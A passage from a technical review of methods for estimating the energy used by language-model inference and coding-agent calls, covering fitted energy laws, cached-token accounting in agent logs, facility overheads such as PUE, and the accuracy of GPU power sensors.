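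The equation with total FLOPs and memory operations is closest to what an inspector might try first. It assigns 1.86 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to each FLOP and 4.32 picojoules to each number read from or written to memory. These values are physically plausible, but the predictions are off by about 40%. Using separate values for prefill and decode reduces the error only to 35% on the full data. The error is probably this large because the memory count includes a complete reading of the weights for every request at each step, although up to 1,024 requests share that reading. The equation with 25 coefficients can assign less energy to each number read from the weights than to each number read from the cache, and SIMPLE leaves the weight reading out of its cache term.

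The measured error of a linear equation that includes model size depends heavily on the test. Zhan and colleagues' version had an error of 10.3% on their own 1,680 runs, and between 9.7% and 12.0% when they left out one image resolution at a time, but the same models appeared in the fit and the test. An equation of the same form had an error of 45% on text requests to a model that wasn't in the fit.

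The 13% error may not hold under other conditions, because the unseen models ran on the same type of chip, with the same software, load and range of lengths as the fitted ones. The error also varied between models, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. An inspector who adds up thousands of calls can expect random errors to cancel, but a coefficient that is wrong for a particular model skews the estimates for all of its calls in the same direction. If SIMPLE predicts 13% too little for every call in a log, the total will also be 13% too low.

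### Checks against other measurements

Vartziotis and colleagues, in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, built an estimator for H100s from published energy costs of hardware operations. It uses 0.52 picojoules per FLOP and 11.68 per bit moved to or from memory, then adjusts the memory traffic with three factors that depend on model size. For 500 input and 500 output tokens, the estimates differed from measured energy as follows:

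| Parameters | Estimate, watt-hours | Measured, watt-hours | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 billion | 0.0118 | 0.0093 | 27% |
| 24 billion | 0.0324 | 0.0263 | 23% |
| 70 billion | 0.1707 | 0.1792 | 5% |
| 72 billion | 0.1707 | 0.2333 | 27% |

The measurements come from *From Prompts to Power* (Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2025), which reports over 32,500 measurements across 21 hardware configurations and 155 model architectures and uses them to develop predictors based on the request, the model and the hardware. Vartziotis and colleagues used the same measurements to set their estimator's three factors, so the errors of 5–27% show how well it fits those data, not how accurate it is on new data.

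The calibration also compensates for an error in the operation count. As noted earlier, the estimator counts six FLOPs per parameter and token instead of two. For the 8-billion-parameter model, correcting this without refitting would remove about 17 of the estimate's 42 joules, leaving it about 23% too low instead of 27% too high. The fitted factors could therefore mislead an inspector who applied them to requests with a different mix of prefill and decode.

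Caravaca's measurements also allow a rough check of SIMPLE. For 500 input and 500 output tokens, SIMPLE predicts 34 joules for Llama-3.1-8B, and the measured value for an 8-billion-parameter model is 33 joules. For Llama 3.3 70B, it predicts 186 joules, but the measured value for a model of that size is 645 joules. The agreement for the smaller model may be partly luck, since the serving conditions may differ. The larger model is far outside the range SIMPLE was fitted on. It also needs more than one H100 at 16 bits, and SIMPLE has no term for communication between chips.

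Other methods try to address these gaps. *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) calculates the latency and energy of basic operations, then uses machine learning to predict those of larger components and the whole system. Its errors on H100s were below 5% for Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen models, and its tests included mixture-of-experts designs. *EnergyLens* (2026) uses a program to search for an equation that fits measured energy. The form of the equation works for chips from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, but users still have to measure a few configurations to set its coefficients. Karfakis and colleagues avoid that step by combining the hardware activity they calculate with a separate energy value for each component, then adding static power. Their method covers training and work spread over several chips, so it could also apply to jobs that agents launch.

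### An agent request

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues applied SIMPLE to the median Copilot request, the worked call from the earlier sections. They counted only the 5,000 fresh tokens in the prefill term, but all 68,000 input tokens in the cache term. All results are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Request | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Prefill, J | Cache reads, J | Constant per token, J | Total, J |
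|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat, as defined in the study | 5,000 | 0 | 247 | 88.8 | 43.2 | 6.1 | 138.1 |
| Agent without caching | 68,000 | 0 | 247 | 1,207.8 | 573.8 | 6.1 | 1,787.7 |
| Agent with caching | 5,000 | 63,000 | 247 | 88.8 | 573.8 | 6.1 | 668.7 |
| Typical chat | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 17.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 23.8 |

Without caching, the agent request uses 13 times as much energy as the study's chat request; with caching, it uses 4.8 times as much. Caching removes 93% of the prefill energy but none of the energy for reading the cache. Each additional output token uses 2.35 joules in the agent request and 0.20 joules in the chat request.

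The chat request in this comparison is unusually long. The study cites medians of 750 to 1,050 input tokens and 80 to 105 output tokens for conversations, and the last row of the table applies the law to a request of that size. The agent request uses about 75 times as much energy as this shorter chat request without caching, and about 28 times as much with caching.

These ratios are extrapolations because the agent's context is almost 17 times as long as the longest input in the fitted data, and even the study's chat request is slightly longer than that input.

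The prefill term is the weakest part of the extrapolation because it grows in proportion to the number of fresh tokens and leaves out attention. This omission matters little for inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, where attention adds at most about 8% to the operations Llama-3.1-8B performs with its weights. But in the agent call, attention to the cached tokens more than triples the operations in prefill. If energy rose in proportion, prefill would take about 280 joules instead of 89.

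The decode estimate agrees better with the earlier calculation from memory traffic, at least on a busy server. SIMPLE gives 580 joules, and the earlier calculation gave 470 to 580 for a batch of seven, the most that fit on an H100 at this context length. The two probably agree because long requests also filled the memory in the fitted data. For a call that runs alone, the memory-traffic estimate was 1,050 to 1,300 joules. With the larger prefill figure, the whole call would use between 750 and 1,600 joules, depending on the load, so SIMPLE's 669 is probably too low. The 12% error on the fitted data is a poor guide to the error on a call like this one.

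### Predicting power from the number of requests

An inspector can compare a log with a meter by predicting the server's power, without estimating the energy of each request. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict this power directly in *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing*, which studies how far a data center could cut its power use by sending some requests to smaller models. Their method has three steps.

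First, they measure how the time per decode step grows with n, the number of requests being served:

time per step = t₀ + t₁ n

Next, they calculate n from the arrival rate. A request needs about s steps, one for each output token plus one for each block of input tokens that the server processes together. In a stable system, the average number of requests present equals their arrival rate times the average time each one stays. With λ requests arriving per second, this gives

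n = λ s t₀ / (1 − λ s t₁)

Finally, they read the power from a curve fitted to measurements of the same model, chip and mix of request lengths. The curve starts at the idle power, rises steeply with the first requests and then flattens.

Patel and colleagues tested the method with vLLM on four types of NVIDIA chip, using models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on single chips. The table gives the MAPE for each prediction:

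| Predicted quantity | H100 | RTX 5090 | RTX 8000 | V100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Power, from the measured number of requests | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| Power, from the arrival rate | 5.3% | 6.9% | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| Number of requests, from the arrival rate | 10.6% | 9.8% | 30.1% | 31.0% |

The headline error of 2.8% is for a different quantity, the range between the lowest and highest total power that the researchers could reach by moving requests between models. They ran groups of four servers, three with a larger model and one with a smaller, and the predicted range was off by about 2.8% on average. By coincidence, they also report a 2.8% error for the power of Llama-3.1-70B on four H100s.

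On the V100, the method's estimate of the number of requests is off by 31%, but its estimate of power is off by only 9%. Near full capacity, λ s t₁ approaches 1, so the denominator in the formula for n approaches zero and a small error in the step time causes a large error in n. The power curve is nearly flat there, so the error in n has little effect on the power estimate.

Power is also easier to predict in percentage terms because it varies less. On the curve for a single H100 discussed earlier, power less than doubles between one request and 128, so a constant guess of 400 watts would be off by at most about a third. Energy per token can vary 33-fold with request length alone, so a constant guess for it would be much less accurate.

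A power model can be accurate to within a few percent and still not show how much energy a particular agent used. Dividing a server's power by the number of requests it completes per second gives the average energy per request. If the log records that rate, the average has the same percentage error as the power. But the same average could come from 1,000 similar requests or from 990 short ones and 10 very long ones.

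Even an accurate power model can be a weak test for hidden work, because power barely changes with the number of requests when batches are large. But hidden requests would slow every decode step, so the declared calls would take longer than the step-time formula predicts. An inspector could look for that delay in the call durations in the agents' log.

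## Token records from agents in use

In use, agents make calls with much longer contexts than researchers have used to fit energy equations, and most of that context comes from a cache. An agent's estimated energy use therefore depends heavily on how the estimate treats cached tokens. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) treated them in four different ways for the same log and got totals from 10 to 456 kilowatt-hours.

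### Ten weeks of one engineer's work

The log comes from an engineer who used Claude Code on six software and research projects between 9 June and 18 August 2026. It covers 752 tasks in 42 sessions, each a single conversation with the agent. The engineer's main conversations contain 3,723 model calls and 0.99 billion tokens, counting a token again each time a call reads it.

| Token type | Tokens | Share |
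|---|---:|---:|
| Read from cache | 940,461,095 | 94.75% |
| Written to cache | 48,302,053 | 4.87% |
| Output | 3,618,355 | 0.36% |
| Other input | 167,541 | 0.02% |

For each token it wrote, the model read about 260 from the cache. Almost all new input went into the cache after prefill, so it appears in the log as cache writes rather than input. Someone who used only the log's input and output fields would miss 99.6% of the tokens.

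The context grew as sessions went on. In sessions with at least 20 calls, the average number of cached tokens per call rose 5.3-fold, from 70,000 in the first tenth of the session to 372,000 in the last. Within a single task it rose only 1.4-fold, so most of a task's context came from earlier tasks. Output per call stayed about the same, so a rate per output token measured early in a session would be too low for later calls.

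The raw files also contain many duplicates. Claude Code writes a separate record for each part of a response, such as text or a tool call, and repeats the full token counts in each one. Adding up all the records would give 2.10 billion tokens instead of 0.99 billion. A resumed session also begins with a copy of the earlier one, and counting these copies would add 28% to the correct total. Vartziotis and colleagues removed both kinds of duplicate with two independently written programs, which gave identical results.

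### One log, four totals

The lowest total comes from EcoLogits, an open-source estimator by Rincé and Banse. It calculates the energy of the AI chips from the output alone:

chip energy in watt-hours = T_out × G × (1.167 × 10⁻⁶ × N × e^(−0.01121 n) + 4.053 × 10⁻⁵)

Here G is the number of chips that hold the model, N is the number of active parameters in billions, and n is the batch size, which EcoLogits sets to 64. EcoLogits then adds energy for the rest of the server and multiplies by PUE. The equation doesn't include input length. *The Real Cost of Context* (Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompts in the datasets behind EcoLogits have a median length of 44 tokens. The median context in the engineer's log was about 153,000 tokens.

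For the other three totals, Vartziotis and colleagues extended their earlier estimator, *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, which adds up the energy of arithmetic and memory traffic. One version leaves out cached tokens, another counts the energy of reading their cache entries during decode (the attention reads), and the third treats them as fresh input. The typical call in the table has 804 fresh tokens, 153,355 cached tokens and 389 output tokens.

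| Estimate | Treatment of input | Typical call, Wh | Whole log, kWh | Range, kWh |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EcoLogits | Ignores all input | 0.71 | 9.9 | 7.2–13.5 |
| Cached tokens omitted | Charges fresh tokens only | 0.66 | 36.8 | 18.5–73.4 |
| Cache-aware | Also charges attention reads of cached tokens | 11.5 | 248 | 105–585 |
| Cached tokens as fresh | Charges prefill for the whole context | 30.1 | 456 | 232–895 |

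The figures for facility energy are modeled and include 106 sub-agent runs as the main log recorded them. The ranges reflect uncertainty about model size, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Third-party estimates put the active parameters of Claude Sonnet at 44 to 132 billion and those of Claude Opus at 67 to 200 billion. The main figure is the geometric mean of the results for the low and high sizes.

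This step adds fresh input and changes how chip energy is calculated, which raises the estimate from 10 to 37 kilowatt-hours. It makes almost no difference for the typical call, which had only 804 fresh tokens. But calls averaged about 13,000 fresh tokens because some had to process a very long context from scratch, and those calls probably account for much of the increase.

The step from 37 to 248 adds the cached context, mainly the energy to read it again for every output token. In the typical call, the chips read about 60 million cache entries, one for each token of context at each decode step. At the low estimate of Sonnet's size, the model would have about 70 layers and each entry would be 289 kilobytes, so the chips would read 17 terabytes. The estimator counts 96 picojoules for each bit read, which comes to 3.7 watt-hours before server overhead and cooling.

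The estimate rises from 248 to 456 when it counts the energy of prefilling about 0.95 billion tokens that the server had cached. Caching therefore saved about 46% of the energy, according to this estimator.

Compared with leaving cached tokens out, counting their attention reads raises the total for the engineer's log 6.7-fold, and treating them as fresh raises it 12.4-fold. The SIMPLE law of Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues gave similar factors for the median Copilot call, 4.8 and 13. The two methods therefore roughly agree on the relative effects, but this doesn't confirm the absolute figures.

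### Assumptions behind the gap

At the low estimate of model size, attention reads account for about 90% of the energy in the cache-aware estimate. The energy for these reads depends on how much data the chips read and how much energy it takes to read each bit.

Vartziotis and colleagues tested the first part by timing three open models on H100s. They sent each prompt twice so the second run could use the cache. Decode time per token rose almost linearly with context length, up to 93,000 tokens for two of the models. For the two models that could reuse the cache, prefill on the second run took only 0.2–9% as long as on the first, but the median decode time per token stayed within 2%. This supports counting cached tokens at every decode step. The test measured time, not energy, and its longest context was well below the log's median.

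Krupp and colleagues measured energy directly for Mistral-Small-2603, a mixture-of-experts model with 6 billion active parameters. They varied the input from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and began each prompt with a random number to prevent caching. According to their fitted equation, when two H200s served one request at a time, each output token used about 2.0 joules plus 0.031 joules for every thousand tokens of context. With a context of 154,000 tokens, an output token would use 6.8 joules, 3.3 times as much as with an empty context. Requests in a larger batch would share much of the 2.0 joules but not the context-dependent part, so context would probably account for a larger share of the energy per token.

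The energy per bit is much less certain. Vartziotis and colleagues multiply a measured 11.68 picojoules per bit by two correction factors to get 96 for Sonnet and 157 for Opus, but they fitted these factors to much shorter calls. For comparison, an H100 that reads memory at its peak speed while drawing its full 700 watts uses 26 picojoules per bit.

Other measurements are also closer to 26 picojoules per bit than to 96. The energy that Luo and colleagues measured for reading weights on H100s works out to 21 to 27 picojoules per bit, and the cache term in the SIMPLE law works out to about 33. At 26 picojoules per bit, the low-end total would fall from 105 kilowatt-hours to 33, which is 4.6 times the EcoLogits figure for the same model sizes.

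If one of the correction factors represents extra memory traffic rather than extra energy per bit, the energy charge is already close to 26 picojoules and the total falls by only 7%. The timing test gives some evidence against this reading. For Qwen3-8B, decode time grew at 0.97 times the rate expected if the chip read each cache entry once. For Llama 3.3 70B, it grew three times as fast as expected, but the server kept reloading that model, so the result is hard to interpret. Vartziotis and colleagues place their own figures at or near the high end of the plausible range.

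They also varied other assumptions one at a time, starting from the low-end total of 105 kilowatt-hours:

| Assumption | Change | Total, kWh |
|---|---|---:|
| Size of a cache entry | Grouped-query attention → full model width | 105 → 700 |
| Active parameters | Low estimate → high estimate | 105 → 585 |
| Model for all calls | Haiku → Opus | 17 → 172 |
| Attention reads | Included → removed | 105 → 10 |
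| PUE | 1.2 → 1.56 | 105 → 136 |
| Batch size | 64 → 4 | 102 → 115 |

Batch size has little effect partly because the estimator counts the energy for reading the weights only once per call. Counting it at every decode step would add about 1.7 kilowatt-hours with 16 requests in the batch and 27 with only one. Attention reads would still be the largest item in the estimate.

None of these changes alone brings the cache-aware estimate down to the EcoLogits figure, but combining them could bring it much closer. With 26 picojoules per bit and an eight-bit cache, the low-end total would be about 22 kilowatt-hours, three times the EcoLogits figure. Sliding-window layers or a more compressed cache would reduce it further. The direction of the gap is therefore more certain than its estimated size, a factor of 25. Neither estimator has been tested against metered energy for calls with long cached contexts.

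The total also depends on how the engineer used sessions. If every task had started in a new session, the estimate would fall from 248 to 97 kilowatt-hours. That is the largest possible saving, because an agent in a new session might need extra calls to recover lost information. The EcoLogits estimate wouldn't change.

### The cost of fresh input

In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that the energy used by input remains negligible even beyond 100,000 tokens. They measured Llama-3.1-8B on an A100 with vLLM and found that an output token used 750 to 850 times as much energy as an input token.

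The 3.5 seconds that Ruf and Detyniecki report for vLLM can't be the time for a full prefill. Processing 112,000 fresh tokens with this model takes about 4.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which would occupy an A100 for at least 15 seconds at its peak of 312 trillion operations a second. The most likely explanation is that vLLM reused cached tokens, since the prompts repeated the same text and a warm-up run preceded each measurement.

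The runs with the Transformers library took 25.5 seconds, which is physically plausible. They used 7,600 joules, or 0.068 joules per input token, and an output token used about 220 times as much energy as an input token. At that ratio, fresh input would add only about 6% to the output energy in the engineer's log, which has 13 fresh input tokens for each output token. But the ratio applies to a request that runs alone. Batching greatly reduces the energy per output token and does little for long prefills, so fresh input would account for a larger share of the energy on a busy server.

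The estimator of Vartziotis and colleagues overcounts operations threefold, but it assigns each operation only the energy used by the matrix units, 0.52 picojoules. In the same runs, the whole A100 used about 1.6 picojoules per operation, so the two errors roughly cancel for the weight arithmetic.

### Missing sub-agent calls

The main agent in the engineer's log delegated 123 tasks to sub-agents. It waited for 106 of them to finish and ran the other 17 in the background. For each of the 106, the main log includes a token count that covers only the sub-agent's last model call, although it looks like a total.

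One sub-agent made eight calls. The first read no tokens from the cache, and the number rose with each call, reaching 54,079 in the last. The main log shows only that last figure, but the total for all eight calls is 284,186. Vartziotis and colleagues found the separate transcripts of all 106 sub-agents, which cover 1,334 calls. The transcripts contained 59.8 million tokens, about ten times the 6.0 million recorded in the main log.

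The energy estimate for these sub-agents rose much less, from 4.8 to 7.8 kilowatt-hours, because the original estimate covered too few calls but overestimated the energy per call. One reason for the overestimate is that the last call had the largest context of the run, so it used more energy than the average call. The other is that the main log usually didn't include the sub-agent's model. Vartziotis and colleagues had first assumed that it was the same as the main agent's, usually Sonnet or Opus, but most of the calls ran on Haiku. The same tokens take about ten times as much energy on Opus as on Haiku.

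Background sub-agents left no token counts in the main log. Eight of the 17 had transcripts, which added another 2.0 kilowatt-hours. Both corrections together raised the low-end total by 4.8%, from 105 to 110 kilowatt-hours. The increase is small mainly because this engineer rarely used sub-agents. The error could be far larger for a group of agents that delegates most of its work to sub-agents on the same large model.

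The fault depends on the version of Claude Code, and nothing in the log indicates that the count is incomplete. An inspector can avoid the fault by adding up the sub-agents' own model calls instead of using the summary in the main log.

### Cache hit rates in other deployments

The cache hit rate is the share of input tokens that the server takes from the cache. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of Claude Code users, found that if calls didn't share a cache, the users' ratio of prefill to decode tokens would be about 21 times that of chatbots.

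Several other logs show whether the engineer's mix of tokens is unusual. *TraceLab* (2026) collected calls from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and *TokTier* (2026) recalculated the totals for TraceLab's 43 developers. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) followed one developer at a Taiwanese company for two 28-day periods. The developer first used Claude Opus through Anthropic's service, then the open model GLM on the company's own servers. The largest log is from GitHub Copilot. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 761 million of its model calls, made by 3.2 million users in one week of June 2026.

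| Log | Users | Input from cache | Cached tokens per output token | Fresh tokens per output token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vartziotis and colleagues | 1 | 95.1% | 260 | 13 |
| *TraceLab* | 43 | 95.7% | 281 | 13 |
| Peng and colleagues, Claude Opus | 1 | 99.3% | 754 | 5 |
| Peng and colleagues, GLM | 1 | 86.4% | 154 | 24 |
| Liu and colleagues, averages per turn | 3.2 million | 94% | 136 | 9 |

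The engineer's log closely matches the one from 43 developers, so its token mix isn't peculiar to one person. The two periods at the Taiwanese company differ much more from each other, with 0.7% of input needing prefill with Opus and 13.6% with GLM. The model, agent software and servers all changed at once, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them. Context length probably contributed, because the same amount of new text is a smaller share of a longer context. Opus calls averaged about 480,000 input tokens and GLM calls about 73,000, though the two systems counted requests differently.

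The Opus calls needed less prefill per output token than the GLM calls but read about five times as much cached context, so a high cache hit rate doesn't mean low energy use.

The 93% cache hit rate often given for Copilot is the ratio of two medians, 63,000 cached tokens and 68,000 input tokens. The median hit rate of individual calls was higher, about 98%. Using 98% instead of 93% reduces the number of fresh tokens in a call of median length from 5,000 to about 1,400. For Llama-3.1-8B, this would cut the operation count of the worked call by more than two-thirds. The 94% in the table comes from average token counts and is better for estimating a total, because averages account for the few calls with very large amounts of fresh input.

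Liu and colleagues define a turn as everything the agent does between one user message and the next. Within a turn, about 90% of input came from the cache. The share fell to 55% on the first call of a new turn with the same model, largely because servers delete old cache entries while the user is away. After a switch to another model, it was 8%, because one model can't use another's cache.

How much a pause lowers the cache hit rate depends on the service. In Copilot, the median hit rate was at least 95% after pauses of less than two minutes, but close to zero after more than ten. In the *TraceLab* data, *TokTier* found that an average of 58% of a call's input still came from the cache after pauses of 15 to 60 minutes, and 17% after longer ones. An inspector shouldn't apply one provider's hit rate to another's log.

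Long sessions also lose their cache through compaction, in which the agent replaces much of its history with a summary. Compaction occurred in 7.8% of Copilot sessions, but those sessions accounted for 44% of all tokens. The median compaction removed 73% of the input tokens. Writing the summary takes an extra model call with a long input, and the next call must prefill most of the new, shorter context.

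Copilot's output counts also leave out reasoning tokens, which the model has to decode like any others. The median of 247 output tokens is therefore too low for any call that involved reasoning. The SIMPLE law's estimate of 669 joules for this call has the same problem. If the model wrote one reasoning token for each visible one, the estimate would rise to about 1,250 joules.

### What a usable log contains

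The errors in these logs suggest which records an inspector needs. The agent software can supply most of the records about calls, but records about the model and its servers have to come from the company that runs them.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| One entry per response, with a unique identifier | Duplicate entries more than doubled the engineer's token count |
| Cached, cache-written, other input and output tokens for every call | Different treatments of cached tokens gave totals from 37 to 456 kWh |
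| Reasoning tokens, with a note on whether the output count includes them | Copilot's counts omit them |
| Exact model for every call | The same tokens take ten times as much energy on Opus as on Haiku |
| Every sub-agent call, with a link to the main agent | The main log missed 90% of the tokens of sub-agents it waited for |
| Start time and duration of every call | Needed to match calls with server records and to find pauses that emptied the cache |
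| Failed, repeated and compaction calls | They use energy even if they add nothing to the final answer |
| Operations per token, size of a cache entry and number format | Changing the assumed size of a cache entry alone moved the total from 105 to 700 kWh |
| Type and number of chips, and batch occupancy over time | The same tokens use different amounts of energy on different servers |
| Identifier of any computing job that a command starts | Token counts don't cover the job's operations |

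Call durations can partly make up for missing hardware records. Krupp and colleagues compared response times from Mistral's commercial service with those of 15 setups of their own, then used the energy equation of the closest match. That setup was a pair of H200s serving one request at a time, which is unlikely for a busy commercial service. It was also a loose match, taking 3.9 milliseconds per output token before the effect of context, compared with 6.7 for Mistral's service. Different hardware can also have similar response times but draw different amounts of power, so an inspector would still need the provider's records of chips and batches.

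## From chip energy to the facility meter

Most of the estimates so far cover only the AI chips. A meter at the building's supply also records the electricity that keeps those chips running, so an inspector has to add several terms before comparing the two:

facility energy = PUE × (chip energy + other server energy + network energy + standby energy)

Other server energy goes to host processors, memory, fans and losses in the server's power supplies. Network energy goes to the switches that connect the servers. Standby energy goes to machines that the operator keeps ready for failures or peaks in demand. PUE then accounts for cooling and losses in the building's power equipment.

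Only some of this energy depends on how many tokens the chips process:

| Term | Rises with tokens | Runs regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Power above the idle level | Idle power with a model loaded |
| Rest of the server | Some processor work, faster fans | Most of it |
| Network | A little | Most switch power |
| Standby machines | None | All of it |
| Cooling and power distribution | Cooling for the extra heat | Fixed losses in the building's equipment |

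*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) compared chip readings with external meters on two types of NVIDIA chip during training. Server power rose linearly with chip power, on top of a constant amount for the host.

That constant can exceed the power of the chip doing the work. For *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) connected a calibrated meter to a server with four H100s. When the server was idle, the meter showed 783 watts more than the chip and processor counters combined. A stress test on the processors and memory raised the gap to 941 watts. The one chip they used for most training runs drew 146 to 305 watts.

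### Google's figure for a Gemini prompt

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, followed nearly this whole chain for Google's Gemini assistant. They measured power at the machines' power supplies, separately for the AI chips and the hosts. They also recorded how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it sat idle. Finally they multiplied by the PUE of the site and divided by the number of prompts. For the median text prompt in May 2025, they report:

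| Component | Watt-hours | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI chips in active machines | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |
| **Total** | **0.24** | |

The total is 1.72 times the energy of the active chips. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a figure closer to a laboratory benchmark, 0.10 watt-hours, which counts only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centers. Including the whole fleet raises the chip energy by a factor of 1.4, and adding the other equipment multiplies the result by another 1.7.

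Elsworth and colleagues leave networks out of their measurement boundary. They estimate that the network inside the data center uses negligible energy for a text prompt, and they exclude the network outside it because Google doesn't control all of it.

The 0.24 watt-hours is also one model's average, not the median of individually measured prompts. The team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models, and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They preferred this to an overall average because a small share of prompts, with many tokens or on underused machines, uses a disproportionate share of the energy. But a facility meter also measures the energy those prompts use, so multiplying 0.24 by the number of prompts would probably underestimate the total.

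### A bottom-up estimate

Oviedo and colleagues, writing in *Joule*, estimated energy per query without access to an operator's meters. They applied their throughput formula, described earlier, to published H100 benchmarks, using 10,000 random combinations of output length, server power and PUE. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median estimate was 0.31 watt-hours per query, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.16 to 0.60. These queries had 500 input tokens and a median of 300 output tokens. For long reasoning queries, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, the median estimate was 3.91 watt-hours, and the middle half ran from 2.15 to 7.05.

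The 0.31 watt-hour median matches Google's figure less closely than it appears to, because it excludes standby machines and network switches. To estimate the total energy of a large service, Oviedo and colleagues multiply by 1.31, the product of 1.08 for uneven demand, 1.10 for the network and 1.10 for spare servers. That would raise the median to about 0.41 watt-hours.

Their total also implies an average well above the median. They estimate 0.73 gigawatt-hours for a billion ordinary queries, or 0.73 watt-hours each. Dividing out the 1.31 factor gives an average of 0.56 watt-hours, 1.8 times the median.

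### Why these figures don't fit an agent call

Google didn't publish the token counts of its median prompt, so readers can't scale the energy figure to longer prompts. The figure also goes out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy of the median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through changes to the models.

The estimate from Oviedo and colleagues can be scaled only by output length. They exclude tool calls and the overhead of managing long contexts, and warn that prefill would use substantially more energy at 100,000 input tokens. Their throughput data show the effect at much shorter lengths. An H100 server running Llama 3.1 405B generated 3,662 tokens a second with 500 input tokens per request, but only 370 with 20,000. At constant power, each output token would use about ten times as much energy with the longer input. Prefix caching would reduce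 that factor, but the median Copilot call has 68,000 input tokens, more than three times the longer input in this comparison.

A task also takes many calls. Cho and colleagues' single agent used 57 kilojoules (16 watt-hours) per software bug, more than 100 times the chip energy of the median Gemini prompt.

Disclosures from other operators are harder to use. Elsworth and colleagues cite OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours but didn't state what the figure covered. They also cite a July 2025 report from the French company Mistral, which gives 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 400-token response. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, still considered Mistral's report the best data available in February 2026, but complained that it didn't separate training from inference.

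### Idle capacity

Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) warns that published benchmarks often come from highly optimized, busy systems, while companies' systems may have uneven demand and long idle periods.

The server figures in Oviedo's study allow a rough calculation of how much unused capacity raises the energy per token. They assume that a server with eight H100s draws 2.7 kilowatts when idle and 11.3 at full load, and that power rises in a straight line between the two. If u is the share of capacity in use, then

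energy per token relative to full load = (2.7 + 8.6u) / 11.3u

At 75% of capacity, the result is 1.08, which is the factor for uneven demand. *Position* (2026), which proposes judging inference by the tokens it produces from a given power supply, cites utilization between 30% and 70%. A token would use 10% more energy at 70% utilization than at full load, 56% more at 30%, and more than three times as much at 10%. The true increase is probably larger, because the power curves described earlier rise steeply with the first few requests and then flatten.

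PUE doesn't measure any of this. A building full of idle servers can have an excellent PUE, because their electricity counts as energy used by computing equipment. Uptime Intelligence's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026) notes that the industry still relies heavily on PUE, although inference demand tends to vary more than training demand. An inspector therefore needs a count of powered-on machines as well as the PUE.

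### How accurate the chips' own counters are

Most of the laboratory measurements in the earlier sections came from sensors built into the chips. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested such sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA cards and, for the cards they could physically access, compared the readings with those of an external meter. Under steady load, most readings were within 5% of the meter. NVIDIA's documentation lists an error of 5 watts, but 5% of an H100's 700 watts is 35 watts. The percentage error was nearly constant for each card but differed between cards, so it should partly average out across many chips.

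Changing loads caused much larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the "instant" power reading updates every 100 milliseconds but averages only 25 of them, so it misses the other 75. When Yang and colleagues ran nine short programs once each and added up the readings, their energy estimates were off by 39% on average. Repeating the programs, varying their timing and correcting for the sensor's delay reduced the error to about 5%.

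Longer runs avoid much of this problem, but the software that reads the sensor can add errors. Kocher and colleagues polled NVIDIA's command-line tool while training small image models. The tool's readings had a correlation of only 0.64 with the external meter's for single passes through the training data, which lasted about 12 seconds on average. In 39% of these passes, the tool returned ten or fewer samples instead of more than a hundred. The correlation was 0.99 over full training runs. Reading the sensor through NVIDIA's software library gave a correlation of 0.99 even for single passes.

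The tool consistently gave lower readings than the meter, a bias that can exist even when the correlation is high. In the full runs on one chip, the median energy was 67 watt-hours and the median error was 8.3, or 12%. On four chips, the error was 12.2 watt-hours out of 132, or 9%. Some of that gap may come from the comparison itself, because Kocher and colleagues had to subtract an estimated 811 watts for the rest of the server.

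They also found two errors that nearly canceled in Code Carbon, a popular tool for estimating emissions. It counted the server's memory as drawing 750 watts, when it drew 12, but left out fans and other parts that the counters don't cover. As a result, its total was only about 10% below the meter.

The reading also depends on the sensor's position. On the cards that Yang's team took apart or examined in photographs, the current passes through the sensor before the circuits that lower its voltage, so the reading includes the losses in those circuits. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) compares sensors inside and outside AMD chips on the Frontier supercomputer. The inside readings were about 9% lower, which McDaniel's team attributes to losses between the two positions. On NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an AI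 chip with a host processor, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" reading covered both, so adding the host's energy would count it twice.

### Matching the clocks

To compare a log with a meter, the inspector has to select the same period in both, but the agent software and the meter use different clocks. The sensor also takes time to respond, and many power readings are averages over the previous second. One-second averages can't separate a short decode from the pause after it, so Vellaisamy and colleagues used the chip's cumulative energy counter instead.

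For a steady power level, McDaniel and colleagues keep only the part of each phase in which the sensor has settled:

usable period = from (start + delay + rise time) to (end − delay − fall time)

On Frontier's chips, the averaged power reading took a few seconds to climb from idle to full power, so it never reached the full height of a one-second burst. Power calculated from the energy counter followed the same burst closely.

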